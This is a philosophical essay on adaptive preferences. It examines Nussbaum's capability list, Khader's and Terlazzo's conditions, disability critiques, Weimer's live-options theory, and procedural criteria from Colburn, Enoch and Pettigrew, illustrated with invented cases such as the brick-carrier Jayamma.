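### Terlazzo's charge of perfectionism

In the early 1990s, Nussbaum defended the capabilities as the central features of a human life. This defence was perfectionist, meaning it held that some ways of living are objectively better and that judgements or policies may rest on this. Later in the decade she adopted a political justification like Rawls's, in which citizens endorse the list of capabilities for political purposes only. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's treatment of adaptive preferences remained perfectionist.

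Terlazzo distinguishes two forms of respect that a state owes its citizens. A state shows primary recognition respect when it leaves citizens free to live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's list meets this demand, since nobody has to use the opportunities on it. A state shows secondary recognition respect when it treats citizens as authorities on their own good, and it can fail to do this without coercing anyone. Terlazzo compares the US Constitution with the Declaration of Independence. The Constitution gives each state two senators, and a citizen can go along with this arrangement while thinking it a poor one. The Declaration presents it as a truth that all men are created equal, which implies that anyone who disagrees is wrong. Terlazzo thinks that a state which adopts the capabilities as the elements of a fully human life similarly implies that citizens who see no value in one of them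 are wrong.

Nussbaum could answer that her list now resembles the rule about senators more than the Declaration. Terlazzo has two replies to this, one of which concerns internal capability. Suppose a man grows up thinking only of his own interests and wholeheartedly accepts this outlook. He has neighbours he could care for and was born with the usual capacity to care. Terlazzo argues that he still lacks the capability to care for others, because he cannot see any value in it. If that is right, people have to value an item on the list before they have the option of declining it, so anyone who rejects an item outright lacks the capability for it.

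The argument works better for some capabilities than for others. A man who sees no point in caring for anyone may be unable to do it, because part of caring for someone is thinking that they matter. But a woman who thinks elections are worthless can still vote, and someone who finds novels dull can still read one. For most items on the list, it seems enough that a person understands why others want them. Terlazzo acknowledges that Nussbaum does not draw the argument's conclusion about value.

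Terlazzo's other reply is more damaging. It concerns two women who both believe that girls should not go to school, one of whom went to school while the other never had the chance. If a preference counts as adaptive only when it results from deprivation, the educated woman remains an authority on her own good. The other woman has an adaptive preference and, on Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum, can recover from it only by coming to value education. Even if she later attended school, thought hard about the question and reached the same conclusion, her preference would still count as adaptive because of its content. The state would then give her less credit than the educated woman, having already treated her worse.

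Nussbaum might say that a preference is no longer habitual once someone who has the relevant opportunity has examined it. This would fit her respectful account of Hamida Khala, and the second woman's preference would no longer count as adaptive. But Nussbaum never states this rule, and she describes some of the desires that conflict with her list as "corrupt and mistaken". Terlazzo is therefore right about the stronger rule, which judges preferences by their content. Her objection has much less force against someone who uses the list only as a reference set and accepts whatever people choose once they have the opportunities on it.

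Terlazzo recommends something close to this. She suggests that adaptive preferences are united by the fact that people would be very unlikely to hold them after considered reflection in better circumstances. Lists like Nussbaum's could then serve as working guides to what tends to stop people from forming their own preferences, without anyone having to claim that a person who still disagreed was wrong about the good. A state that used the list this way would still have to judge which circumstances are better for reflection, but it could defend schooling, for instance, on the grounds that it helps people think, without calling it part of every good life.

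### Khader's three conditions

According to Terlazzo, Khader takes the opposite view, that Nussbaum was wrong to abandon perfectionism, but also thinks Nussbaum's method of drawing up the list is elitist. Under Khader's own definition, which Robeyns gives in her chapter for LibreTexts, a preference is adaptive only if it meets three conditions.

First, the preference must be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing. This excludes the preference of the fox, who can live well on other fruit, and probably that of the retired villager. Khader would not call the villager's preference adaptive unless his evenings at home were harming him, whichever alternative his daughters imagine. In Jayamma's case, the tester would have to show that carrying bricks for low pay harmed something basic, such as her health or her ability to feed her children.

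The person must also have formed the preference under conditions that do not favour her basic flourishing. A rich man who reads about hermits, gives away his money and half starves in a hut may be making a terrible mistake, but he did not form the preference in deprivation.

The last condition is the counterfactual one already mentioned, that the person would not have formed the preference in better conditions. Suppose a poor woman keeps a religious fast so severe that it harms her health. The tester has some reason to think she would have kept it anyway if well-fed members of her faith keep the same fast, but reason to suspect that poverty explains it if only the poor women of the village do.

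This condition involves a much larger change than adding one job to a list, because the tester has to imagine the person forming her preferences in different surroundings, perhaps from childhood. A loan or a job may change too little. The chapter *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving microfinance, and theorists disagree about what to say when a preference survives better options. The condition also depends on what the tester believes about people in general. Testers who think nearly everyone seeks basic flourishing when they can will expect any preference against it to disappear under good conditions, so for them the counterfactual adds little to the judgement that the preference is harmful.

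### Working out the list together

Khader reduces the tester's power by giving the women concerned a part in the testing. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of that name, calls her approach deliberative perfectionism. Under this approach, public institutions may intervene when women have inappropriately adaptive preferences. The institutions start with only a vague idea of flourishing, one that needs as little philosophical justification as possible, and make it more precise in discussion with the women.

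In Robeyns's description, a practitioner who suspects that a group has adaptive preferences first talks with its members to find out how those preferences affect their basic flourishing. If she still has good reason for her suspicion, she discusses it with them, and together they look for a way to change things. Robeyns cites the social scientist Ina Conradie's project with women in a South African township as an example of this kind of deliberation.

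An invented case shows why it can help to start with a vague idea. In a farming village, the women eat after their husbands and sons and say that they prefer to. A development worker believes that flourishing requires enough food. If her list of basic goods included families eating together, she would judge the women's preference to be adaptive. Because it includes only "enough food", she has to ask questions, and the women tell her that there is plenty left for them after the harvest but very little in the three months before the next one. They like the custom but worry about the lean months. The alternative worth testing is therefore a full grain store, since a shared table may not matter to them.

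The same vagueness is a disadvantage when the discussion fails. Suppose the women also say that a pregnant woman needs less food than usual. The worker can't determine from her general idea of flourishing how much food is enough, so she must either accept their view or appeal to a more definite standard from nutrition science, which did not come from the discussion. Another worker talking to the same women might choose a different standard. The worker may also control the project's money, which would give the women a reason to agree with her that has nothing to do with flourishing. A precise list at least gives the women a written standard they can hold an official to.

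Robeyns says cultures agree more about basic flourishing than about flourishing in general, which is a good reason for Khader to keep her starting point modest. But people often agree on "health" or "respect" because they have not yet said what the words require. Terlazzo objects to the perfectionism itself, which she thinks undermines an otherwise excellent account. Deliberation weakens her objection, since the women help to decide what flourishing means for them. The objection still has some force, because a woman who rejects the worker's idea of basic flourishing altogether begins the conversation with her preferences already suspected of being defective.

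### Disabled people who are content

Disabled people are a hard test for any list, because many of them say their lives go well without abilities that most people consider basic. Nondisabled people often don't believe them. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes on the supposed common sense that it is worse to be disabled. Barnes points out that most people in the 1950s thought it common sense that it was worse to be gay.

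In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), Barnes directs this complaint at the capability approach. As Begon reports it, Barnes argues that this approach treats a physical disability as the absence of one or more basic goods, such as bodily integrity or physical health. A disabled life therefore cannot be as good as a similar life without the disability. Someone who prefers it must have adapted to her misfortune, so the theorist can ignore what she says. The contentment of disabled people would be some of the best evidence that disability is not always bad, but the theorist rejects it because the theorist has already assumed that disability is bad.

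Barnes proposes looking at what influenced the preference. We may distrust a preference influenced by a social wrong, such as abuse or kidnapping, but we should not distrust one influenced by an intrinsic feature of the person, such as her sex or sexuality, even if that feature makes her life harder. Barnes counts disability among these intrinsic features. Her companion paper, *Disability, Minority and Difference*, defends the view that disabled people form a legitimate minority group, although this view does not imply that anyone may cause a disability or withhold medical treatment for one.

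Begon accepts much of this criticism of Nussbaum but wants to keep the capability approach. Her answer depends on separating two meanings of "adaptive preference". A preference is well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to a person's own interests, and justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, but he isn't entitled to them. A widow who gives her food to her children may be making an informed choice, because she cares more about them than herself or expects them to support her later. Her preference may serve her interests as well as anything could in her situation, but it doesn't justify a government giving her less food or medical care.

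Begon says that a preference may be called "justice adaptive" if someone formed it without the central capabilities at a minimum threshold. The person must have had these opportunities but need not value them. This removes the most serious circularity in Nussbaum's account, since a woman who has had real economic opportunities can reject them and still have her view counted. Some circularity remains, because someone must draw up a provisional list to decide whose views count in revising it. Begon also lets the list change over time. A person in the sixteenth century with the health care available then could have reliable preferences about health, while an Indian widow in the 1940s with equally poor health could not, because by then she was entitled to more.

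Whether disabled people's preferences count then depends on whether they have the capabilities. Begon argues that deaf people, blind people and many people who use wheelchairs can have every capability on the list in a society that accommodates them. Barnes quotes a passage by Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, about a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Begon uses the passage to argue that the capability to use one's senses does not require all five. On this view, a deaf woman who likes being deaf has not rejected anything on the list. If she lives where deaf people cannot get meaningful work, and says that nobody needs such work to live well, Begon would set that opinion aside until the woman has had the chance to do such work.

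This is a good answer to Barnes in these cases, but it depends on the list's wording. If the item were "the ability to see and hear", the same woman would fall below the threshold and her contentment would be suspect. Begon has reasons for the broader wording, since the capabilities are supposed to be the essentials of a dignified life and Keller's life was plainly dignified. But we can judge that her life was dignified only if we take her testimony seriously before we apply the test.

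Begon's position is less comfortable for people with severe paralysis or chronic pain. She holds that these conditions remove a central capability whatever society does. If someone with such a condition considers mobility or freedom from pain inessential to a good life, she thinks that view should not determine what everyone else is entitled to. She adds that few people hold this view and that excluding it implies nothing about their rationality. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), she likewise says that only well-being adaptive preferences are irrational, but she calls all adaptive preferences nonautonomous, which disabled people may find almost as unflattering.

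It seems reasonable that a few people should not be able to remove mobility from a list that protects everyone. Begon's reason for excluding them is less convincing. She says that people must experience an opportunity before we can rely on their rejection of it. But most of those who call mobility essential have never lived without it, and she does not require them to have done so. Her test also has an unclear result for a man who walked until he was forty and then became paralysed. One of her formulations allows us to discount his present view because he formed it without the capability, but another does not, because he has long experience of walking. He has lived both with and without mobility, so he is better placed to judge its importance than nearly anyone else in the discussion.

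### The floor and the particular options

A list does restrict which alternatives a tester can choose. In the earlier example of the woman who works unpaid at home, nothing on Nussbaum's list requires the tester to offer her an annuity. But a town job without childcare or safe transport would hardly give her the listed capability to seek work, so the tester has reason to describe the job with both. Because the list sets a minimum for the reference set, a tester who wanted the woman to pass could not simply leave out paid work.

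A list of basic goods can include the opportunity to work on equal terms without specifying which job to use as the alternative. A factory, a school kitchen and a tailoring workshop might each give this opportunity to a woman who prefers to stay at home. If she would leave home for the workshop but not for the factory, her preference fails the choice version of the test when the workshop is the alternative and passes when the factory is, although both jobs meet the same minimum. Sen declines to fix a list and would leave even that minimum to public discussion.

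It is also unclear at what point in life a person has to be above the floor. Robeyns reports that Tania Burchardt, using data on British children born in 1970, found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds with the capability to stay in full-time education chose to do so. A tester who considers only their options at sixteen would accept a decision to leave school, even in some cases that would seem suspect to a tester who considers the years in which they formed their hopes.

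The list gives even less guidance for people who are already above its minimum. The retired villager may well have everything that Nussbaum wants a government to secure for him, and his daughters would still have to choose whether to test his preference against the late bus or the flat in town.

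## Must the alternatives be good, or only worth considering to the person?

Khader and Terlazzo disagree about whether a theory of adaptive preferences needs an account of the good life, but both hold that a preference is a person's own if she keeps it while valuable alternatives are open to her. If Jayamma had turned down the moulding job and kept carrying bricks, neither philosopher would attribute her preference to her narrow circumstances.

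Both write of "better" alternatives, but the philosopher Steven Weimer points out in *Political efficacy, respect for agency, and adaptive preferences* (2017) that they need good ones. A job that pays six rupees a day is better than one that pays five, but it is still a bad job, so a woman who turned it down would show little about what she wants.

Khader clears a preference if the person would keep it among valuable alternatives, even if she never gets them, while Terlazzo clears it only if she has actually had them. To judge the poor woman's religious fast, Khader could rely on what well-fed members of her faith do. Under Terlazzo's version, her preference remains suspect until she herself has had plenty to eat and has gone on fasting. This saves the tester from guessing what she would do, but it also keeps a woman with firm convictions under suspicion for as long as other people fail to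 give her better options.

Terlazzo also requires the preference to survive reflection on the alternatives, whereas Khader requires only that the person keep it. Someone who has always eaten after her husband, and who continues to do so without thinking about it once there is enough food for everyone, would meet Khader's requirement but not Terlazzo's.

Terlazzo and Khader also mean different things by "her own". Terlazzo means that the preference is autonomous. Khader says only that it is really the person's, and Weimer doubts that her theory can explain why. He argues that in a perfectionist theory like hers, a preference is authentic if it fits the person's flourishing. A woman may consider several good alternatives and still choose something that harms her, and her preference would be inauthentic however freely she chose it. Khader could count free choice as one element of flourishing,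 but that alone would not make a harmful preference compatible with it. Weimer concludes that Khader has to appeal to autonomy.

Khader has a partial answer in the counterfactual condition of her definition. A preference that persists when someone has good alternatives is probably not an effect of deprivation, and she can say so without any view about authenticity. But this explains only why the word "adaptive" does not fit, not why an official who cares about flourishing should leave a well-off woman to starve herself. Khader seems to need Weimer's premise to explain that.

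### Judging the options instead of the choice

Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, starts from autonomy and calls her account of it indirectly substantive. It requires that the person had genuinely valuable options, whether or not they chose one of them. Unlike a directly substantive account, it does not rule out any preference because of what it is for, such as a wish to obey one's husband in everything.

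This fixes the fault she found in Nussbaum's theory. A woman who never went to school and thinks girls should not go could show that her opinion is not adaptive by attending school later and still holding that opinion on reflection.

Terlazzo's 2014 article discusses a harder case, in which a woman wants her genitals cut because she genuinely finds uncut genitals ugly. Terlazzo objected to a state telling such women that their considered convictions could never be compatible with their flourishing, even if it left them free to act on those convictions. She drew on Rawls's view that a just society must give its citizens the social basis for believing that their plans are worth carrying out. An official who applied her later account would ask whether uncut women in the woman's community can marry, earn a living and keep their friends. If they can't, the official could criticise the community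 for leaving her so few good options, without telling her that her taste is mistaken.

### Raz's adequate range

The requirement that options be good comes from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. According to Davradou and Wood (2000), in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics*, Raz thought autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, independence and an adequate range of options. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, retells Raz's example of a man who has fallen into a pit that contains enough food and water to keep him alive. Nobody pushed or tricked him, but he can make only trivial choices, so he cannot direct his own life.

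Raz admitted it was enormously difficult to say how much control is enough. He suggested that a person's options must together let him use all the capacities that people have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving about, stimulating the senses, using the imagination and feeling affection. He must also be able to decline to develop any of these capacities. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community offers all of this, although he is sure it does not support autonomy. He allows that a fuller list of drives might give the right result, but whoever extended the list would have to know already that the Amish community should fail the test.

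Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good, and that it requires only morally acceptable options. On this view, a chance to steal from the kiln would not have improved Jayamma's range of options. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that Raz's claims here are too strong, and Wall gives an example that supports this conclusion. The painter Paul Gauguin, in Bernard Williams's telling, abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this was immoral, but that Gauguin still had an interest in being able to do it because he had already invested so much of his life in his art. Wall adds that a person may gain some autonomy by deliberately turning down a worthless option.

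An excellent option may be of no use to someone who cannot take an interest in it. Wall describes a man who has organised his life around a family farm and loses it when market pressures drive such farms out of business. A government offer to retrain him as an accountant might be good by any ordinary standard and still not give him a life on his own terms.

For this reason, the options have to be live as well as valuable. A live option is one that the person recognises and finds worth serious thought. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, cites William James's essay *The Will to Believe*, which uses "live" in this sense. For James, whether an option is live depends on who is considering it, so the same job can be live for one sister and not for the other.

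### Weimer's objection and his two theories

Weimer agrees that autonomy requires live options but not that they must be valuable. In his view, a preference is a person's own if her deliberation could have made a difference to whether she held it. Careful thought is not always enough, because someone brainwashed into a preference may reflect at length on how to satisfy it. The person must be able to consider whether to have the preference at all, which she can do only if she can seriously imagine having a different one. She need not make a conscious choice, and may just get a sense of her options and drift towards one.

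Wall makes a comparison that supports Weimer. Two sets of options look equally worthwhile to a person, but the options in one set are in fact better. Wall judges that set to be of higher quality because he cares about how well her life goes, although he says both sets serve her interest in realising autonomy equally well. If he is right, Terlazzo has made the value of the options a condition of autonomy when it belongs in an account of welfare.

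Weimer also thinks that a theory based only on autonomy is a poor political tool because it leaves out whether a preference does any harm. For example, if the retired villager has never had a good alternative to spending his evenings at home, Terlazzo's account gives a tester reason to call his preference adaptive. But he is comfortable and well fed, and a government has more urgent things to investigate.

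Weimer therefore outlines two mixed theories, which combine a condition about autonomy with one about flourishing. Under both, a preference is adaptive only if it is incompatible with the person's basic flourishing. What we can call the valuable-options theory also requires that she had no valuable live alternative. The live-options theory instead requires that she had no live alternative at all. The table compares both theories with Terlazzo's account, assuming that the person has reflected on any live alternatives she had.

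| The preference | Her live alternatives | Terlazzo | Valuable-options theory | Live-options theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None valuable | Adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Harmful | At least one valuable | Not adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Harmful | Some, but none valuable | Adaptive | Adaptive | Not adaptive |
| Harmful | None | Adaptive | Adaptive | Adaptive |

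Any preference that is adaptive under Weimer's live-options theory is also adaptive under the valuable-options theory, because someone with no live alternatives has no valuable ones either. The theories therefore differ only over people who keep a harmful preference after considering nothing but bad alternatives.

Adding options also has a different effect here. In the choice version of the counterfactual test, with a fixed ranking, it could only make the test harder to pass. Weimer's theories look at the alternatives that the person had and did not take, so if she keeps her preference, each additional live alternative can help clear it of being adaptive and can never count against it. A tester who wants to clear her preference will therefore be tempted to describe every passing thought as a live option.

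The valuable-options theory gives results much like Khader's, since most conditions that favour flourishing also let people find good options and consider them seriously. Weimer thinks the theory better explains why those options matter, which is that they let people determine their own preferences. But his objection to Terlazzo seems to count against this explanation. If a person can also determine her preferences by considering bad options, self-determination does not explain why the options must be good.

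### The man who does not want help

Weimer applies the live-options theory to a clinically depressed man who prefers not to seek help. The man may sincerely believe that he can flourish without it, and most people would think he is wrong.

We can fill in the case in several ways. If he thought seriously about seeing a doctor and decided against it, he had a valuable live option, and neither theory gives grounds to call his preference adaptive. If nothing except staying as he is seemed worth considering to him, he had no live alternative, and his preference is adaptive under both theories if it is incompatible with his basic flourishing.

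The theories disagree about a man who has seriously considered only one alternative, a mail-order tonic that does nothing, and who never thought seeing a doctor was worth considering. His preference is adaptive under the valuable-options theory but his own under the live-options theory. Weimer holds that such a preference is not a proper object of social scrutiny, even if the rest of us see no value in it or in the alternatives he considered.

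This is hard to accept in the case of the tonic. Depression can make treatment look pointless, so the illness may have determined which options seemed worth considering to him. We can't tell from his having considered a tonic whether he was able to consider seeing a doctor.

The live-options theory seems more plausible in other cases. A devout widower might refuse counselling without a second thought, but seriously consider a pilgrimage before deciding to stay at home and bear his grief alone. Under the valuable-options theory, a tester who sees no value in pilgrimages would have to say that the widower had no good options. If the tester also thinks that grief is ruining the widower's life, the preference for staying at home would count as adaptive. The widower could fairly complain that this verdict depends on the tester's opinion of his religion. The live-options theory requires only that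 he took the pilgrimage seriously.

Whether a preference is harmful can be unclear. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from that of another. The depressed man might be glad now that everyone left him alone, but wish in five years that someone had insisted. Under the live-options theory, we have to choose between these perspectives only if he had no live alternatives.

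### When deprivation narrows what seems worth considering

As the tonic case illustrates, what a person finds worth considering may itself result from her deprivation. Terlazzo quotes Nussbaum's remark that lasting inequality may create "emotional barriers to full participation", so that people do not use opportunities they seem to have. She adds that a woman whose husband beats her may be unable to imagine a life without the beatings, even if she does not think they are acceptable. Such a woman would not seriously consider leaving, even if the law permits it and her parents would take her in.

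The live-options theory works well when the woman can imagine no alternative to her present life. Her preference for that life is then not autonomous, and since it does her serious harm, it is adaptive.

Partial narrowing is probably more common, and here the theory works badly. Jayamma may never have considered moulding bricks, because employers gave that work only to men. But she may well have weighed the kiln against construction and farm work. If so, on this theory she had live alternatives, and her preference for carrying bricks was her own. The employers' rule would have kept her from considering the better job but left her enough bad ones for her preference to count as autonomous. Likewise, if the man in the pit began, after some years, to take seriously the question of whether to eat now or later, his preference for eating later would be his own, even though he was still in the pit.

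Weimer could reply that autonomy comes in degrees, as he and Terlazzo both assume. Someone with two live options would have less autonomy than someone with ten, and the man in the pit would have hardly any. This reply helps, but it requires the tester to count options. Carrying bricks, carrying stones and carrying sand could count as three jobs or as one. A tester who says they are too similar to give Jayamma much of a choice is relying on some view about which differences between jobs are important.

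He could also require that a person's sense of what is worth considering developed in decent conditions. Jayamma's did not, so the test would no longer clear her preference for the kiln. But the tester would then have to say which conditions are decent, which seems hard to do without saying which options people should have had. That would make the live-options theory very similar to its rival.

### Respect and criticism

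Weimer thinks the valuable-options theory is a good political tool but is hard to reconcile with respect for people's agency. He thinks the live-options theory has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and he prefers it because he gives priority to respect.

Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) gives him some support. She argues that defining autonomy to require social conditions that meet a moral standard has perverse conclusions, including when people appeal to autonomy to limit paternalism. Suppose that officials may not override an autonomous choice, and that nobody is autonomous without good options. A rich woman who refuses a medical examination is then protected from interference, while a poor woman who refuses it for the same reasons may not be. The state would also have more freedom to overrule the poor woman because it had left her without good options.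 The valuable-options theory has this result whenever the poor woman's preference is harmful, unless its supporters insist that the only proper response to an adaptive preference is to provide more options.

The live-options theory protects the poor woman, provided that she had another option to consider. But it also ends the inquiry early. In *First among equals*, Pennings and Symons ask whether some autonomous preferences in medicine deserve more scrutiny than others, namely those that are based on social injustice and may perpetuate it. Under the live-options theory, this question does not arise for a patient who had a live alternative. That seems too quick if, say, a woman once considered taking half the dose but turns down treatment because she believes that her husband's health matters more than hers.

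The rule that kept women from moulding bricks was unfair whatever Jayamma preferred, so neither theory is needed to criticise it. The loss matters when an official relies on what people say they want, for example to decide which jobs a training scheme should cover. If Jayamma asked only for a softer pad to carry the bricks on, then under the live-options theory, the official would have no reason to doubt that she wanted this most.

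The official could still use each theory for a different decision. Because Jayamma has live alternatives, good or bad, the official would have a reason to take her request at face value and buy the pad. If none of those alternatives is good, the official would also have a reason to open the moulding course to women and let her spend a day there before she decided whether it was worth considering.

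## Can a procedural criterion replace the list?

An official who opens the moulding course to Jayamma has already judged that moulding bricks is a better job than carrying them. A procedural criterion is meant to spare officials such judgements, but philosophers use the phrase for two different proposals. In one, the tester looks at how a preference came about and distrusts it if the process was bad. She supposedly needs no reference set, because she is studying the person's past instead of imagining a better present. In the other, the tester keeps the counterfactual test but lets the people concerned choose the alternatives in a fair discussion. Either proposal can be carried out without the other.

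### Causes that have to stay hidden

Elster thought that adaptive preferences form through a process the person is unaware of. Colburn agrees that this matters, but he locates the fault in covert influence. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference but would no longer do so if she knew about it. He does not object to unconscious processes as such, because hunger and sleepiness also arise without any decision, and nobody thinks they threaten a person's autonomy.

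He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film, and in the interval the audience wants ice cream and thinks this is because it is delicious. If the manager told them about the frames, some might find a reason of their own for wanting ice cream, and others might come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone would no longer explain a sincere wish for ice cream. Similarly, the fox cannot go on thinking that the grapes are sour once he sees that his only ground for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

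A Stoic, by contrast, can know exactly why she wants less than she used to. Colburn can therefore clearly distinguish adaptation from character planning, which he thinks Elster never managed to do. He even allows for character planning by someone who fails to change her own desires and deliberately asks an expert in covert persuasion to change them. She knows that she chose this, although she doesn't know the expert's methods.

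The example of the retired villager shows how the criterion might work. Suppose he came to like his evenings at home because the last bus left so early, and one of his daughters points this out. If he can agree that the timetable got him into the habit and still enjoy his evenings, he had merely overlooked the cause, and the influence was not covert. If he has persuaded himself that the town is dull, and could not keep believing this once he saw that he believed it only because of the bus, the influence was covert. His daughters seem to have reached a verdict without choosing whether to test his preference against a late bus or a flat in town.

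They still have to choose which cause to tell him about. The younger daughter thinks he stays in because he has lost his friends, and he might react differently to that suggestion. His evenings lacked many things besides a later bus. To find out which absence explains his preference, it is natural to imagine supplying each one and ask whether he would still have come to prefer staying in. This is the counterfactual test again, and it uses a reference set. Colburn's criterion also fixes part of the informational baseline, since the tester has to suppose that the person knows why she has her preference.

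People can also resign themselves openly. Colburn mentions someone who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Nothing about this is hidden, and he classes it as character planning, though he adds that we may still think something is wrong with her situation. An official who looked only for covert influence would have no reason to question her taste. Colburn can accept this, since he claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself, not that it is sufficient.

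Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed in this way. An invented case gives this doubt some support. A man takes up running because, without realising it, he wants to be like his older brother, and the wish would lose its hold on him if he noticed it. We might say that he didn't entirely decide for himself to run, but it would be odd to conclude that his local council should ignore his request for a running track.

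### What the person would endorse

A tester could ask the person about her preference instead of investigating its causes. On this proposal, an adaptive preference is sound if the person endorses it when she thinks about it. Many preferences that theorists distrust would pass. For example, someone who gave up a hopeless ambition may be glad that she did, and the tester would have no right to tell her otherwise.

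How much she has to reflect is less clear. People can reflect on preferences that form a loop and endorse every one of them, so some reflection isn't enough. But nobody could meet a requirement to reflect critically with full information about all the alternatives. Under any requirement in between, whether she endorses her preference may depend on which alternatives she considers. The woman who works unpaid at home might endorse her preference when she compares it with field labour, but have second thoughts when she compares it with the town job that comes with childcare and transport. A requirement to reflect doesn't specify which comparison she should make.

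A person's endorsement of a preference may also have adapted. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's case of a wife brought up to obey her husband, who does not want to wash the dishes but wishes she did not have such disobedient wants. If the tester gives priority to the attitude she endorses, the test will favour the obedience she was taught over her reluctance. In *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, Pettigrew (2024) describes a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women. He then comes to prefer being someone who prefers them, and so on at every level. His attitudes agree only because all of them have adapted.

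*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) discusses a woman in a conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She identifies completely with this preference, and Enoch thinks that her complete identification makes her less autonomous. A defender of endorsement could reply that if no part of her objects, there is no self whose wishes the preference violates. Enoch finds this reply too depressing to accept unless we have no other option, because it would mark the absolute victory of oppression.

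### Injustice in the history of a preference

Enoch concludes that the tester has to look outside the woman's mind. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violated the person's own rights helped to shape it in an appropriate way. He thinks the content of the preference doesn't settle the matter, because another woman might go hungry for her husband out of love, in a society that doesn't expect it, and her preference could be entirely her own. Outside influence alone doesn't disqualify a preference either, since every preference has outside causes.

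He illustrates this with two versions of the fable. In the usual one, nobody wronged the fox, so his change of heart does not count as nonautonomous on this criterion. In the other, the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a story. If the fox then stopped wanting them, his new preference would be nonautonomous. A preference can be more or less nonautonomous, depending on how serious the injustice was and how much it shaped the preference.

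This does not mean that officials may simply overrule the hungry woman, because doing so would still attack her sovereignty. Enoch distinguishes sovereignty from nonalienation, both of which people call autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation if what happens reflects her own deep commitments. The woman's decision about her food is as sovereign as anyone's, but he thinks it lacks the value of nonalienation because the injustice shaped the commitments it reflects.

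The criterion depends heavily on the phrase "in an appropriate way". Enoch imagines that a kidnapper holds him for years in a room with a piano and not much else. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. Without the crime he might never have touched a piano, yet he thinks the preference is his own, because the injustice of his confinement had nothing to do with his liking for the piano. He admits that he cannot say exactly what separates this case from that of the hungry woman. The example counts against treating a preference as suspect whenever the person would not have formed it under just conditions.

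Enoch has to establish that a preference is adaptive before he can apply his criterion. To do so, he openly relies on the same comparison as the ranking version of the counterfactual test. A teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer, discovers that she lacks the talent to compose. She has adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would do so even if she could have been a great composer.

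Enoch applies the same reasoning to a woman who agrees to become a man's third wife in the Mormon community that John Stuart Mill discussed. Her preference is more plausibly adaptive if she prefers the marriage to life in a more egalitarian society than if she merely prefers it to staying unmarried where she is. Enoch says we have to ask what she prefers the marriage to, and we can't answer that from the history of her preference until someone has specified the alternative.

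To say that injustice shaped Jayamma's attitude to her work, the tester must also have some view of what a just history would have offered her. It might have been training as a moulder, equal pay for carrying bricks or several years of school. Each would have given her a different past, and perhaps different preferences. The women near Mahabubnagar who did not complain about their dirty water raise the same question. If the government owed them clean water, their acceptance is suspect on this criterion. If the water was bad because of the local geology and nobody had a duty to improve it, they are more like the fox in the original fable.

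Enoch acknowledges that his criterion is not morally neutral. He draws on Robert Nozick's work on coercion, in which whether someone is making a threat can depend on what the other person could rightly expect. The tester therefore needs an account of people's rights instead of a list of goods. This could be an advantage, because someone can hold that the kiln owners wronged Jayamma by refusing to train her without believing that moulding bricks is part of a good life. But Nussbaum also relied on entitlements when she included the vote in the reference set and left out the career in opera, so the two approaches are more alike than the word "procedural" suggests.

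### Good preferences from unjust conditions

Pettigrew raises two concerns about this criterion. One is that people can form preferences because of oppression and still be autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who values solving problems by himself. He cannot stop street attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to love working with them, and would now choose collective action even if he could succeed on his own. His preference changed because oppression left him no individual solution, yet it is hard to believe the new preference is any less his own.

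In another of Pettigrew's cases, a society believes that men are born wise, so it never criticises or restrains boys. It corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel, much as good parents do elsewhere. The women adapt to these restrictions and end up with sound values, while the men end up with rotten ones. The society treats the women unjustly by assuming they lack moral sense, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that their preferences lack autonomy.

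Enoch could treat the activist like the kidnapped pianist. Oppression brought him to the group, but the work itself won him over. This reply seems right, although it is harder to extend to the women, whose restrictions shaped their values directly. It also shows that, until someone says what makes a causal route appropriate, a defender can dismiss any awkward example by calling its route appropriate or inappropriate as needed.

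Pettigrew is more definite in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). His main example is Holt, who never wanted children but has one to escape social stigma and pressure from a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees raising a child. Imaginative play, which used to seem dull and repetitive, now seems a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have another child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, because Holt's new preference came from sustained attention to what raising a child is like.

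He contrasts Holt with two people whose consent seems defective. One gives a visitor an ornament because she learned to want only what others wanted, after her family punished her for wanting anything for herself. The other agrees to a very risky operation because novels, schools and politicians have all taught him that only productive lives are worth living. According to the Blog of the APA, the threat of punishment gave the first person little opportunity to form a different preference. The second had the opportunity to think but lacked the resources to do it well, such as access to alternative ways of thinking.

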